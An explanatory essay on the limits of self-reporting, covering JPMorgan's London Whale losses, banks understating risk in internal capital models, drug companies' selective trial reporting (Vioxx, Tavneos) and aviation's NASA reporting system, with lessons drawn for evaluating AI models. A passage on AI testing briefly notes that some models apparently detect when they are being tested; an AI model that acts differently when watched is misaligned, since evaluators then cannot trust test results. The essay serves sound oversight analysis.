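The two inquiries agree on most of the chronology but differ over how far up the bank the blame should go. The task force concentrated on the traders, Drew's management and weak controls in her office, and concluded that Dimon could have done more to test what he was told. The Senate investigators found a wider problem, a culture in which staff routinely ignored breaches of limits and attacked risk measures that gave unwelcome results. They also concluded that the bank had misinformed its investors and regulators.

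The task force and the Senate investigators also disagreed about the portfolio's purpose. The task force accepted that the bank had meant it to protect against a credit crisis. The Senate investigators pointed out that JPMorgan couldn't produce documents showing which assets the portfolio was hedging, and they regarded the trades as a bet with the bank's own money. The bank's version may describe 2007 fairly well, but by March 2012 the portfolio would have added to the bank's losses in a crisis.

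The task force had an obvious conflict of interest, because its members worked for Dimon. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, pointed to a sentence in which the task force called its views on Dimon "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached". JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) says that a committee of the bank's directors, with its own lawyers, reviewed the evidence and agreed with the task force in substance, but that regulators might see the facts differently. Still, the task force was much more forthcoming about how the controls had failed than about Dimon, and it disclosed the spreadsheet error and the pressure on the reviewers, both of which embarrassed the bank.

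The directors recommended that the board's risk committee approve any decision to hire or fire the chief risk officer, and that management consult the committee about the officer's pay. Those changes would make it easier for a chief risk officer to confront a chief executive. They would have done less to help Weiland, who saw the $6.3 billion figure first but was several levels lower.

### Who paid

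In September 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million to the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. It also admitted wrongdoing to the SEC, which was unusual at the time. A month later it paid another $100 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which had accused the bank's traders of recklessly using manipulative tactics. The penalties came to about 5% of the record $21.3 billion profit that the bank reported for 2012 despite the losses.

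Dimon kept his job, but the board cut his pay from $23 million to $11.5 million for 2012 and delayed some of his share options. Drew left in May 2012, and the bank took back as much pay as its rules allowed from the people most directly involved.

American prosecutors charged Martin-Artajo and Grout in 2013 with hiding the losses. Iksil avoided charges by agreeing to testify against them. Neither defendant ever appeared in court. According to the Department of Justice, a Spanish court refused to extradite Martin-Artajo in April 2015, and the government had already concluded that seeking Grout's extradition from France would be futile.

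The department moved to drop the charges in July 2017. *U.S. to drop criminal charges in 'London Whale' case* (Stempel, 2017) reported that prosecutors had decided they could no longer rely on Iksil's testimony because of things he had recently said and written. Fredrikson's *“London Whale” Case Shows Difficulty of Assigning Individual Blame for Corporate Behaviors*, a law firm's commentary, cites a New York Times report that he had begun to blame the bank's top executives instead of his former colleagues. The SEC dropped its civil case against the two traders the following month. Fox Business' *SEC to Drop Civil Charges Against Ex-J.P. Morgan 'London Whale' Traders* attributes that decision to the same doubts about Iksil.

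The collapse of the cases doesn't establish that the traders valued their positions honestly, because no jury heard the evidence, and no court decided whether Iksil was right about the executives. Britain's regulator imposed the one significant penalty against an individual in 2016. It fined Achilles Macris, who ran the Chief Investment Office's London operation, £792,900 for failing to be open with it about the portfolio's troubles in the spring of 2012.

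## Do banks understate their risks when they use their own models?

JPMorgan's traders wanted a lower VaR so that they could keep trading. A bank itself also has a reason to want a low VaR, because regulators use such figures to set how much capital it must hold. Economists who compared banks' estimates with later losses, and with other banks' estimates for the same borrowers, found that banks tend to report less risk when a low figure benefits them more. It is much harder to establish whether anyone does this on purpose.

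### The bargain

A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its shareholders. It absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Banks generally find capital more expensive than borrowed money, so they want to hold less of it than regulators would like.

In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that sets international standards, agreed on a rule that gave each broad class of assets a fixed weight and required banks to have capital equal to 8% of the weighted total. Ordinary company loans had a weight of 100%, so a €100 million loan required €8 million of capital whether the company was financially sound or close to bankruptcy. Weaker companies paid more interest, which gave banks a reason to prefer lending to them.

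To fix this, the committee let banks use internal models, their own statistical models of their risk. From 1996, banks could use VaR models to set the capital for their trading. Basel II, the committee's 2004 agreement, extended this to loans. A bank could estimate each borrower's probability of defaulting within a year, and the regulators' formula converted that estimate into required capital.

In return, banks had to have their models approved and regularly checked. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes how this worked in Germany. A bank had to show that it had already used a model internally for at least three years. Supervisors examined the model before it could affect required capital, and the bank had to validate it again every year. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the paper's data applied for approval.

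Suppose a bank has €10 billion of unsecured loans to companies that each have a 0.54% chance of defaulting within a year. Under the Basel II formula, it needs about €609 million of capital. If its model estimates the chance at 0.38%, it needs only €519 million, and the €90 million difference could support another €1.7 billion of similar loans. Among a thousand such borrowers, the two estimates differ by fewer than two expected defaults a year, a gap that random variation could easily hide.

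### Counting the bad days

Regulators can backtest a bank's trading models by checking their forecasts against the bank's results. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) applies this test to one-day value at risk (VaR), a threshold that losses should exceed on only 1% of days. Every quarter, the bank counts how often its losses exceeded VaR over the previous 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce two or three of these exceptions.

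The bank's required capital is normally three times its VaR over a ten-day period. Too many exceptions raise the multiplier.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance that an accurate model has at least this many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | – |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 10.8% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 4.1% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.4% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.4% |
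| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | Less than 0.1% |

In the yellow zone, the bank can avoid the increase only by showing that its model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is meant to be automatic. Supervisors should also investigate, and they can withdraw approval of the model. The committee hoped to catch faults such as a computer dividing by the wrong number, which is roughly the error JPMorgan's spreadsheet made in 2012.

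The committee acknowledged that the test was weak. A model's VaR should cover 99% of days, but a model that covers only 97% still lands in the green zone 12.8% of the time, and one that covers 98% does so 44% of the time. If daily results follow a bell curve, the first model's VaR is about a fifth too low and the second's is about 12% too low.

The penalty is also mild. The Basle Committee chose multipliers that would roughly restore the capital an accurate model would have required. If a bank's VaR is a fifth too low and it has eight exceptions, it must hold 3.75 times 80% of the true figure, which equals the three times that an honest bank would have held all along. Extra scrutiny from supervisors is a real burden, but the multiplier alone does not penalize the bank for the time it held too little capital and could use the money elsewhere.

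### When capital runs short

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, used these exceptions to look for understatement. They collected 497 quarterly observations from 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter, and the banks averaged 0.54. But the average was 0.09 in the calm years from 2002 to 2006 and rose to 1.52 during the financial crisis, from 2007 to 2009.

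A bank that takes bigger risks should report a higher VaR, so its losses should still exceed that VaR on only one day in a hundred. Each day when they do is called an exception. The researchers could look for understatement by counting exceptions, without knowing how risky each bank's trading was. They compared each bank with its own average and controlled for shocks that hit all the banks in the same quarter. When a bank's ratio of equity to assets was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter.

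Begley and colleagues estimate that this corresponds to a VaR about 20% too low. In 2008 the average bank in their sample needed about $1.7 billion of capital for its trading, so a fifth of that would be more than $300 million. In the quarter after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same shortfall in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

The crisis could have caught a bank unprepared, so that it lost capital and its model failed at the same time, without any deliberate understatement. To test this explanation, the researchers used the threshold between the green and yellow zones. A bank already heading for the yellow zone has less to lose from another exception, but its model is unlikely to become much worse right at the threshold. Banks with four to eight exceptions in the previous three quarters averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28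 for banks with three or fewer.

This test is less convincing than the main result. Only 24 of the 445 observations fell in the yellow group. Banks were in that group because their models had recently failed, so models that stayed bad could produce much of the gap. The study is good evidence that VaR was least reliable when capital was short, but it can't show what anyone at the banks intended.

A bank can also lower its reported risk through choices that are easy to defend. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* that reported risk varies systematically with a bank's choice of simulation method, holding period and amount of past data. Banks with little equity tended to choose less conservative methods.

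### German loans that defaulted too often

German banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, which gave Behn and colleagues something close to an experiment. For several years, a company might owe money to one bank that already used its own model to set its required capital and to another still waiting for approval. Both banks had to estimate the chance that the company would default within a year, but only the first bank's estimate affected its required capital. For the same company in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected required capital.

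The lower estimates were also less accurate. From 2008 to 2012, banks predicted an average default rate of 1.8% for loans under approved models, but the actual rate was between 2.1% and 3.0% every year. For loans whose models were still awaiting approval, they predicted an average of 2.6%, and the actual rate was between 1.9% and 2.6%.

Banks underestimated defaults by the largest proportion on the loans they rated safest, where a small cut in the estimate reduces required capital the most. In the quarter of loans rated safest, they predicted that 0.06% would default, but 0.53% did. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more than the rules required for the unsecured part of these loans.

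The best evidence about what the banks knew comes from the interest they charged. In a smaller sample where the researchers could work out the rates, loans under approved models had an average interest rate of 8.8%, compared with 7.9% for the others. A lender who thought these borrowers were safer would have had little reason to charge them more. Still, the people who set a loan's price may not run the risk model, and the researchers don't allege outright fraud.

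Banks also did not cut their estimates when an existing loan moved to the new system. Supervisors would probably have noticed such a cut. The understatement was worse on loans made after the reform. A winner's curse could explain this. If a company borrows from whichever bank is most optimistic about it, even models that are right on average will understate the risk of the loans their banks win. Or the approved models may have been too rigid, because supervisors discouraged banks from overriding them often.

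Behn and colleagues can't exclude the winner's curse, but they think the interest rates suggest that banks knew about the risk. Rigidity is a weaker explanation because the mismatch between required capital and actual losses was larger under the rules that gave banks more discretion.

### Several banks, one borrower

Banks often share large loans, and American regulators collect each bank's estimate of the same borrower's risk. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) used these estimates from 15 banks between 2010 and 2013 to measure how far each bank's estimate was from the median for the same loan. One bank's default estimates were 25% below the median on average, and another's were 69% above it.

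Banks with less capital gave lower default estimates, by 0.07 percentage points for each percentage point by which their ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets was lower. Across whole portfolios, the gap in estimates between banks with low and high capital reached about one percentage point, which could change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third. The link was stronger for large loans and for private companies, where outsiders have less information to challenge the estimate.

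The comparison measures disagreement, so it can't show which bank was right. The banks with less capital might have been accurate and the others too cautious. A bank that is comfortable with risk might hold little capital and sincerely see less danger in its borrowers, but the link between capital and risk estimates remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time. Banks do disagree honestly. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues link differences between banks' estimates to their credit models and access to private information, as well as to their incentives.

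Random mistakes wouldn't consistently correlate with banks' need for capital, as the mistakes in all three studies did. But bankers, like the advisers in the experiments by Moore and colleagues, could produce this pattern without planning to deceive anyone.

### Comparing banks and limiting the gain

Supervisors had trouble seeing the German problem because they assessed models one at a time and didn't know the loans' interest rates. Comparing banks works better, and American regulators have been able to do it since 2009, when they began collecting quarterly estimates for shared loans. If one bank rates a borrower half as risky as its peers do, a supervisor can ask why before the borrower defaults. Comparing banks doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. Plosser and Santos also warn that a bank that knows it will be compared may report what it expects the others to report.

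In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on a blunter remedy, the output floor. A bank's risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of the figure from the standard calculation, even if its own models give a lower one. Suppose the standard figure is €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion. The floor raises the bank's figure to €72.5 billion. Its required capital, at 8%, rises from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion. Nobody has to prove that the models were wrong. But a bank that should report €90 billion can still report €75 billion, because that is above the floor.

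The case against the floor is that standard formulas are crude, and relying on them brings back the problem with the 1988 rules. If the €60 billion figure was accurate, the bank has to hold capital against risks it hasn't taken. It could replace safe loans with riskier ones that earn more interest but have the same standard weight, and its required capital wouldn't rise until its models' estimate passed €72.5 billion. A regulator watching only the standard figure would see no change.

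The approved German models understated how many borrowers would default, but they were better than the unapproved ones at identifying which borrowers would. A bank can use such a model to choose its borrowers without using it to set its own capital. Behn and colleagues favour simpler rules that leave banks less discretion. They doubt that models supplied by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would adapt to those too.

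The Federal Reserve already runs its own models in stress tests, which estimate large banks' losses in an imagined crisis and affect how much capital the banks must hold. In September, the Federal Reserve Board (2026) finalised changes to make the tests more transparent. Transparency lets outsiders check the Fed's work, but it could also help banks find the risks that its models underestimate.

### The rules in late 2026

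International standards still include backtesting, and the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* now also covers individual trading desks. The European Union is phasing in the output floor under a law that took effect in January 2025. The floor is set at 55% for 2026 and is due to rise to the full 72.5% in 2030, with temporary concessions for some loans. The EU has repeatedly postponed its new rules for trading risk.

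In 2023, American regulators proposed to stop large banks from using their own models to set capital for loans. They dropped the proposal in March 2026 and issued a new package, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) noted that the new package set no deadline, which made it harder for banks' risk teams to get resources to prepare. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that the Fed was preparing to finalise the rules. Under the existing rules, large American banks that use their own models for loans must also meet the minimum under the standard calculation.

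### Forecasts that nobody can score

Regulators and economists can catch banks' errors because the results arrive quickly and in large numbers. A trading desk produces about 250 results a year, and a loan model covers thousands of borrowers. An AI developer that puts the risk of catastrophe from a release at 0.2% will probably never learn whether it was right. Even to rule out a risk four times as high, 0.8%, with the usual 95% confidence, it would need about 370 releases without a disaster. Each release would also be a different model, so that record might not apply to the next model.

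Backtesting in banking has a similar gap. It counts losses that should occur two or three times a year, so it reveals little about the worst crisis in a generation. AI developers could still use part of the method for common events. They could forecast how many jailbreak attempts will succeed in a model's first month, for example, and let outsiders count them. Several evaluators could also rate the same model separately, as banks do with a shared loan. But a developer that predicts jailbreaks accurately could still be badly wrong about a catastrophe, especially one caused by a new kind of failure.

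## What happens when drug companies test their own products?

Drug companies design and pay for most of the trials that determine whether their own drugs go on sale in the United States. Since 1962, though, a company has had to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug works before selling it, which makes it hard to hide a failed trial from the agency. Companies found it much easier to hide failed trials from doctors, and a company that alters its results can deceive both doctors and the FDA.

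### Who does what

Before a company gives an experimental drug to people, it sends the FDA its laboratory results and a plan for the first trial, and the FDA has 30 days to object. In early trials, researchers look for obvious dangers in a few dozen people. In the last trials before approval, they usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment by randomly assigning hundreds or thousands of patients to one or the other.

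The company has to specify in advance the main outcome of these later trials and how it will analyse it. Otherwise it could measure twenty unrelated things and report whichever looked best. Even if the drug did nothing, there would be a 64% chance of at least one statistically significant result. The FDA can also tell a company beforehand what result it would need.

In many large trials, patients and their doctors don't know who is getting the drug, and the company isn't supposed to know either. A data monitoring board, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians, sees each group's results while the trial is running. It can recommend stopping if the drug is doing harm, or if it works so well that giving other patients a placebo would be wrong. Repeated checks make false alarms more likely, so boards normally demand stronger evidence at early checks. If a board checked five times at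 equal intervals and applied the usual 5% standard each time, it would find a difference in about 14% of trials where the drug had no effect.

The company pays the board's members and can legally ignore their advice, but it would later have to explain that decision to the FDA and perhaps to a jury.

After the trials, the company submits its raw data, and FDA statisticians run their own analyses. The law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled studies, and the FDA can refuse approval without proving that the drug is dangerous. Companies' fees pay for much of the FDA's drug review, but a company's fee is not reduced if its drug is rejected.

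Companies must also report to the public. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* sets out the main deadlines. For trials that the law covers, sponsors must register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within 12 months of the trial's primary completion date. The law exempts the earliest-phase trials.

Serious and unexpected reactions have a much shorter deadline. A company generally has 15 days to tell the FDA about one, or seven days if a suspected reaction during a trial is fatal or life-threatening. Once a drug is on sale, the 15-day rule applies whether or not the company thinks the drug caused the reaction.

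### The same trials, reported twice

The FDA keeps its own record of trials, so researchers can check what companies and journals left out. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials, covering 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients, with the journal articles about those trials.

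| FDA's verdict | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

In the journal articles, 48 of 51 trials, or 94%, appeared positive. The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials, or 51%, to be positive. In the 11 trials that journals presented more favourably than the FDA had, the main outcome was not statistically significant, so the articles highlighted a different one. Nine of the articles left out the result for the original main outcome.

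Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes, which express the gap between drug and placebo as a fraction of the spread in patients' scores. The average was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. The drugs beat placebo overall, so the articles exaggerated a real benefit. The study couldn't establish who was responsible for the exaggeration, because journals may have rejected some negative papers that companies wanted to publish.

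The companies had the same commercial interests when dealing with the FDA as with journals. But they had registered their trials and methods with the FDA before they knew the results, so they couldn't quietly drop a trial or change its main outcome. AI developers' system cards are more like the journal articles, because outsiders seldom have a list of planned tests to compare them with.

The published record has improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) covers 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported 47% of the trials that the FDA hadn't judged positive, up from 11% for the older drugs. In between, medical journals had begun to require registration before a trial started, and Congress had made registration compulsory for many trials. The researchers think these changes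 mattered, but lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants could also explain the improvement. Five of the six unpublished trials were of one drug, vilazodone.

Bias can also enter through the design of a trial. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. This review of 75 papers found that industry-sponsored studies had favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If half of the independent studies had favourable results, about 64% of the industry-sponsored ones would. The evidence on harms was too limited to support a conclusion.

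Industry studies did as well as others on the standard checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment, so sloppy methods don't seem to explain their favourable results. A well-run trial can still favour a company's drug if it compares the drug with a weak competitor or a badly chosen dose of a good one. Companies may also have sound reasons to fund trials only of drugs they expect to succeed, which would produce favourable results without bias. But the conclusions of industry studies also matched their own results less often than those of other studies did, and choosing promising drugs can't explain that.

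The pattern continues in recent trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found results favouring the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Successful trials probably attract more citations, so both figures are likely to be higher than for trials in general.

### Late reports and missing results

Trials before approval are too small to find every danger. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. The FDA therefore depends on reports made after a drug goes on sale, and most of these pass through the manufacturer.

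*Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015) describes a study by Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic of 1.6 million reports that companies sent to the FDA over ten years. Companies missed the 15-day deadline for about 10% of these reports. They were late with about 12% of the reports that involved a death and 9% of the others. According to BioPharma Dive, about 40,500 of the 160,383 late reports involved deaths.

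Reports of deaths may take longer to check, and BioPharma Dive cites a Tufts University researcher who warned against putting speed ahead of accuracy. Checking could explain a few extra days, but it is a poor explanation for delays of more than three months, which were also more common for deaths, because the FDA wants the raw report and doesn't ask the company to work out the cause first. The true delays may also be longer than recorded, because companies supply the date they received a report and decide whether it counts as serious. The FDA has reprimanded some companies for abusing both.

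Compliance with the rules on trial results is worse. In 2026 the FDA found that 29.6% of trials very likely to be subject to the law, and past their deadline, had no results on the public register. On 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* cites an independent tracker's lower figure of 21.5%. The law is so complicated that the FDA has to study each trial's file to establish whether it applies. Companies are also not the only ones who fail to report results. Some of the trials had public funding, and academics gain little from writing up a treatment that failed.

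The law allows fines of thousands of dollars a day, but the FDA had never imposed one when it sent the reminders. *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a commentary from the law firm McDermott, counts 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and only eight formal notices of noncompliance. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* (Russo, 2026) reports that the FDA sent two more notices in October, to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma. Companies must give the FDA their results to get approval, but those that fail to post them publicly have so far risked little more than a letter.

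### Vioxx

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Older drugs of its type could cause fatal stomach bleeding, and Merck hoped Vioxx would be gentler. It soon brought in more than $2.5 billion a year.

To test the stomach benefit, Merck ran a trial called VIGOR, in which about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller. The Vioxx group had about half as many serious stomach problems. But the trial's paper, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000, reported 17 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx, about four times as many as among those on naproxen.

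Merck said that naproxen protected the heart, much as aspirin does, and that Vioxx was harmless. To produce a fourfold gap by itself, naproxen would have had to prevent about three-quarters of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. But there were so few heart attacks that the true ratio was very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, as given in the Canadian medical journal CMAJ, was 1.4 to 17.4. At the bottom of that range, naproxen would have needed to prevent only 29% of heart attacks, which was plausible. A placebo group could have shown which drug was responsible, but doctors could hardly leave people with painful arthritis on a placebo for months. VIGOR's monitoring board saw the excess of heart problems while the trial was running, but it couldn't tell which drug was responsible either, and it let the trial continue.

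The paper had also left out three heart attacks, all in patients on Vioxx, which bring the count to 20 and the ratio to 5. In December 2005 the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, published an objection, *Expression of Concern*. A Merck memo that emerged in a lawsuit showed that at least two of the paper's authors had known of the three cases four and a half months before publication. In HealthDay's *New England Journal Charges Merck Deleted Vioxx Study Data*, Curfman said the missing cases undermined the paper's suggestion that only people already at high risk of a heart attack were in danger.

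Merck replied that the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date set in advance, and that they didn't materially change the paper's conclusions. Setting a cut-off in advance normally stops a company from ending the count when the numbers look best. But the cut-off for heart problems was a month earlier than the one for stomach problems, so the trial counted the drug's benefit for longer than its main danger.

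Merck also pointed out that it had hidden nothing from the FDA. ABC News' *Doctors Upset Over Latest Vioxx Revelation* quotes its statement that it disclosed the extra cases to the agency in 2000 and presented them at a public FDA meeting in February 2001. This is a serious defence, and it makes the case resemble the antidepressant trials, because the regulator had the full count while doctors who relied on the journal had the smaller one.

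The FDA was slow to use what it knew. In September 2001 it warned Merck that its promotion of Vioxx played down the heart attacks, but it didn't get the VIGOR findings onto the drug's label until April 2002. At the time it couldn't order a label change and had to negotiate the wording with Merck. Its main alternative was to take a popular drug off the market based on a disputed result.

Evidence from a trial of whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon ended the argument. Merck compared the drug with a placebo this time, and in September 2004 the monitoring board recommended stopping the trial. In the published results, 46 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on placebo, or about seven extra cases a year for every thousand patients. Naproxen couldn't explain the difference, because nobody in the trial had been assigned to take it.

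Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September, within two weeks of the board's recommendation. It believed it could have kept selling the drug with a stronger warning, and an FDA advisory panel later gave that view some support, voting 17 to 15 in February 2005 that Vioxx could return to the market. It never did. Merck acted quickly and at great cost once it had a clear result. Its critics have a stronger complaint about the four years before the withdrawal, when Merck could have run a trial designed to measure the risk to the heart but instead promoted the convenient explanation.

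David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, told the Senate in November 2004 that the agency couldn't protect the country from another Vioxx, a criticism the FDA's leaders disputed. He and his colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Graham thought the agency gave too little power to the staff who monitor drugs after approval, because the office that had approved a drug also decided what to do about its dangers. To act on a danger, officials in that office have to admit that their own decision may have been wrong. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order label changes and new safety studies.

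That same year, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion, about two years of Vioxx sales, to settle most of the American lawsuits. It did not admit fault, and it had won most of the cases that reached a verdict. In 2011 Merck also agreed to pay $950 million and plead guilty to promoting the drug for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use.

### How Tavneos got past the FDA

The FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for a rare disease of the blood vessels, in October 2021. Its maker, ChemoCentryx, had tested it in one large trial with 331 patients. The company wanted to show only that Tavneos was no worse than steroids, but in 2016 the FDA insisted that it show better results after a year. A committee that didn't know which drug each patient was taking decided who was in remission, and its rules prohibited changing those decisions once anyone had seen the results by group.

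According to the FDA's notice in the Federal Register (2026), the first analysis of Tavneos did not show a statistically significant advantage after a year. ChemoCentryx staff who knew which patients had taken the drug checked that reclassifying five of them would make the result significant, then picked nine patients for a second look. The committee reclassified all five, about 3% of the people on the drug, and the company sent the FDA the new analysis without mentioning the old one.

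FDA reviewers had doubts about Tavneos for other reasons, but they didn't find this. It came out in May 2025 in an expert report for shareholders suing ChemoCentryx. Amgen, which had bought the company in 2022, confirmed the main facts but maintained that the reclassifications were appropriate. In April 2026 the FDA's drug centre proposed to withdraw approval. RheumNow reports that Amgen "strongly disagrees". In its defence, Amgen (2026) cites a new blinded assessment of the patients, which it paid the Duke Clinical Research Institute to conduct. *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol* (Kansteiner, 2026) reports that the European Union reversed its authorisation in August.

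Registration and raw data protect well against a company that leaves something out, but less well against one that changes the data before submitting them. The Tavneos analysis and the Vioxx memo both surfaced because lawyers could demand internal documents.

The FDA had also ordered a safety study of Tavneos as a condition of approval, partly to examine the risk of liver damage. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, reports that by autumn 2025 the study had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients. The FDA has since identified dozens of cases of liver damage with a possible or probable link to the drug. Hilzenrath found many other such studies behind schedule. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* is more encouraging. It reports that companies completed the required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten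 drugs, though both reports can be right because a study can finish years late.

Removing a drug from sale also takes longer than refusing to approve one. The FDA's *CDER proposes to withdraw approval of TAVNEOS* explains that the company can ask for a hearing, and that the drug stays on sale until the company withdraws it or the FDA's commissioner orders its removal.

### What AI testing has and lacks

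AI developers already use control groups in some tests for misuse, such as Anthropic's biological weapons trial of Claude Opus 4. For misalignment, they mostly compare a new model with an old one, as OpenAI did when it tested Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol. Like the VIGOR trial, such a comparison can show which of two products is more dangerous but not whether either is safe. Some models can also apparently detect that they are being tested, which is not a problem in drug trials.

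AI developers have only a weak form of agreed outcomes, since they set their own capability thresholds and can rewrite them. If the invented company with forty volunteers had needed a regulator to agree to its plan, a statistician would have objected before the trial began, because with twenty people in each group, a test would miss a real rise from 20% to 45% more often than detect it. The company could still have run the trial, but it would have struggled to present the result as reassuring.

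No American regulator can refuse approval for an AI model as the FDA can for a drug. When the FDA wants to remove a drug from the market, it also has to publish its reasons and offer the company a hearing, whereas the government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 without disclosing its evidence at the time. AI also lacks a close equivalent of the monitoring board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release, but its members belong to OpenAI's own foundation, while METR's staff inside Anthropic are outsiders with no power to stop a release.

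Copying the whole drug system would be difficult even if Congress wanted to. A pill stays the same after approval, but developers keep changing their models, so a regulator would have to decide which changes required a new trial. A drug's final trials often take years, and a developer would probably have replaced its model by then. Registering a test plan takes far less time. Before running any tests, a developer could give an external evaluator a dated list of them, with the number of volunteers and the result that would count as alarming. The evaluator could then compare the list with the system card, as Turner and colleagues did with the FDA's files.

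## Why does self-reporting work in aviation, and why did it fail with the 737 MAX?

On 1 December 1974 an air traffic controller cleared TWA Flight 514 to approach Dulles airport, near Washington. The crew took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet immediately. That altitude was safe only closer to the airport, and the plane hit a mountain 25 nautical miles from Dulles, killing all 92 people on board. According to a NASA newsletter, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and barely missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn TWA's.

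### Confessing to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted to hear about near misses like United's. Pilots had good reason not to tell the FAA, which can fine them or suspend their licences. So the FAA paid NASA, which can do neither, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976.

Anyone can send in a report, and most come from people who work in aviation. A NASA analyst reads each one and removes any details that could identify the sender. If the report describes a fixable hazard, such as a misleading chart, NASA alerts the organisation responsible. It also publishes reports in a newsletter and a searchable database.

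In return, the sender gets limited protection. If the FAA finds that a pilot broke a rule, it waives the penalty as long as the pilot reported the incident to NASA within ten days, didn't break the rule on purpose and has no other violation on record from the past five years. The FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or incompetence.

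The ten-day limit helps explain why this works. Suppose a pilot climbs 400 feet above the assigned altitude and corrects the error a minute later. The pilot doesn't know whether a controller noticed, and may not find out within ten days. Filing a report takes half an hour and protects the pilot from a penalty if the controller did notice, so even a pilot who cares little about other people's safety has a reason to confess.

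NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026, a quieter month, airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports, and mechanics sent only 260. NASA issued 36 alerts that month.

### What the reports can't measure

NASA credits the system with contributing to several reforms, including a 1981 rule that bans unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. But NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented. American flying has become much safer since 1974, and AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, attributes this partly to clearer communication with controllers and to devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. Like the reporting system,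 both changes followed the TWA crash, so it is hard to tell how much the system added.

We can't settle the question by counting reports either. Suppose pilots stray from their assigned altitude 1,000 times in one year and report 300 of those errors. The next year they stray 600 times and report half. NASA would receive 300 reports in both years, even though errors had fallen by 40%. NASA also doesn't check whether the reports are true, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

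Airlines run similar programmes, in which a committee from the company, the FAA and usually the union reviews each report and can order retraining instead of punishment. These programmes have the same weakness. When reports of rule violations fell in a programme for charter and business operators in 2025, the foundation that runs it warned that employees might simply have stopped taking part, according to AIN (2025).

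Many airlines fill this gap with data from flight recorders, which show how often crews descend too fast or land too far down the runway, even when no one reports it. Pilots' reports then help explain why it happens. AI developers could similarly search transcripts of what their models did and also ask staff what went wrong.

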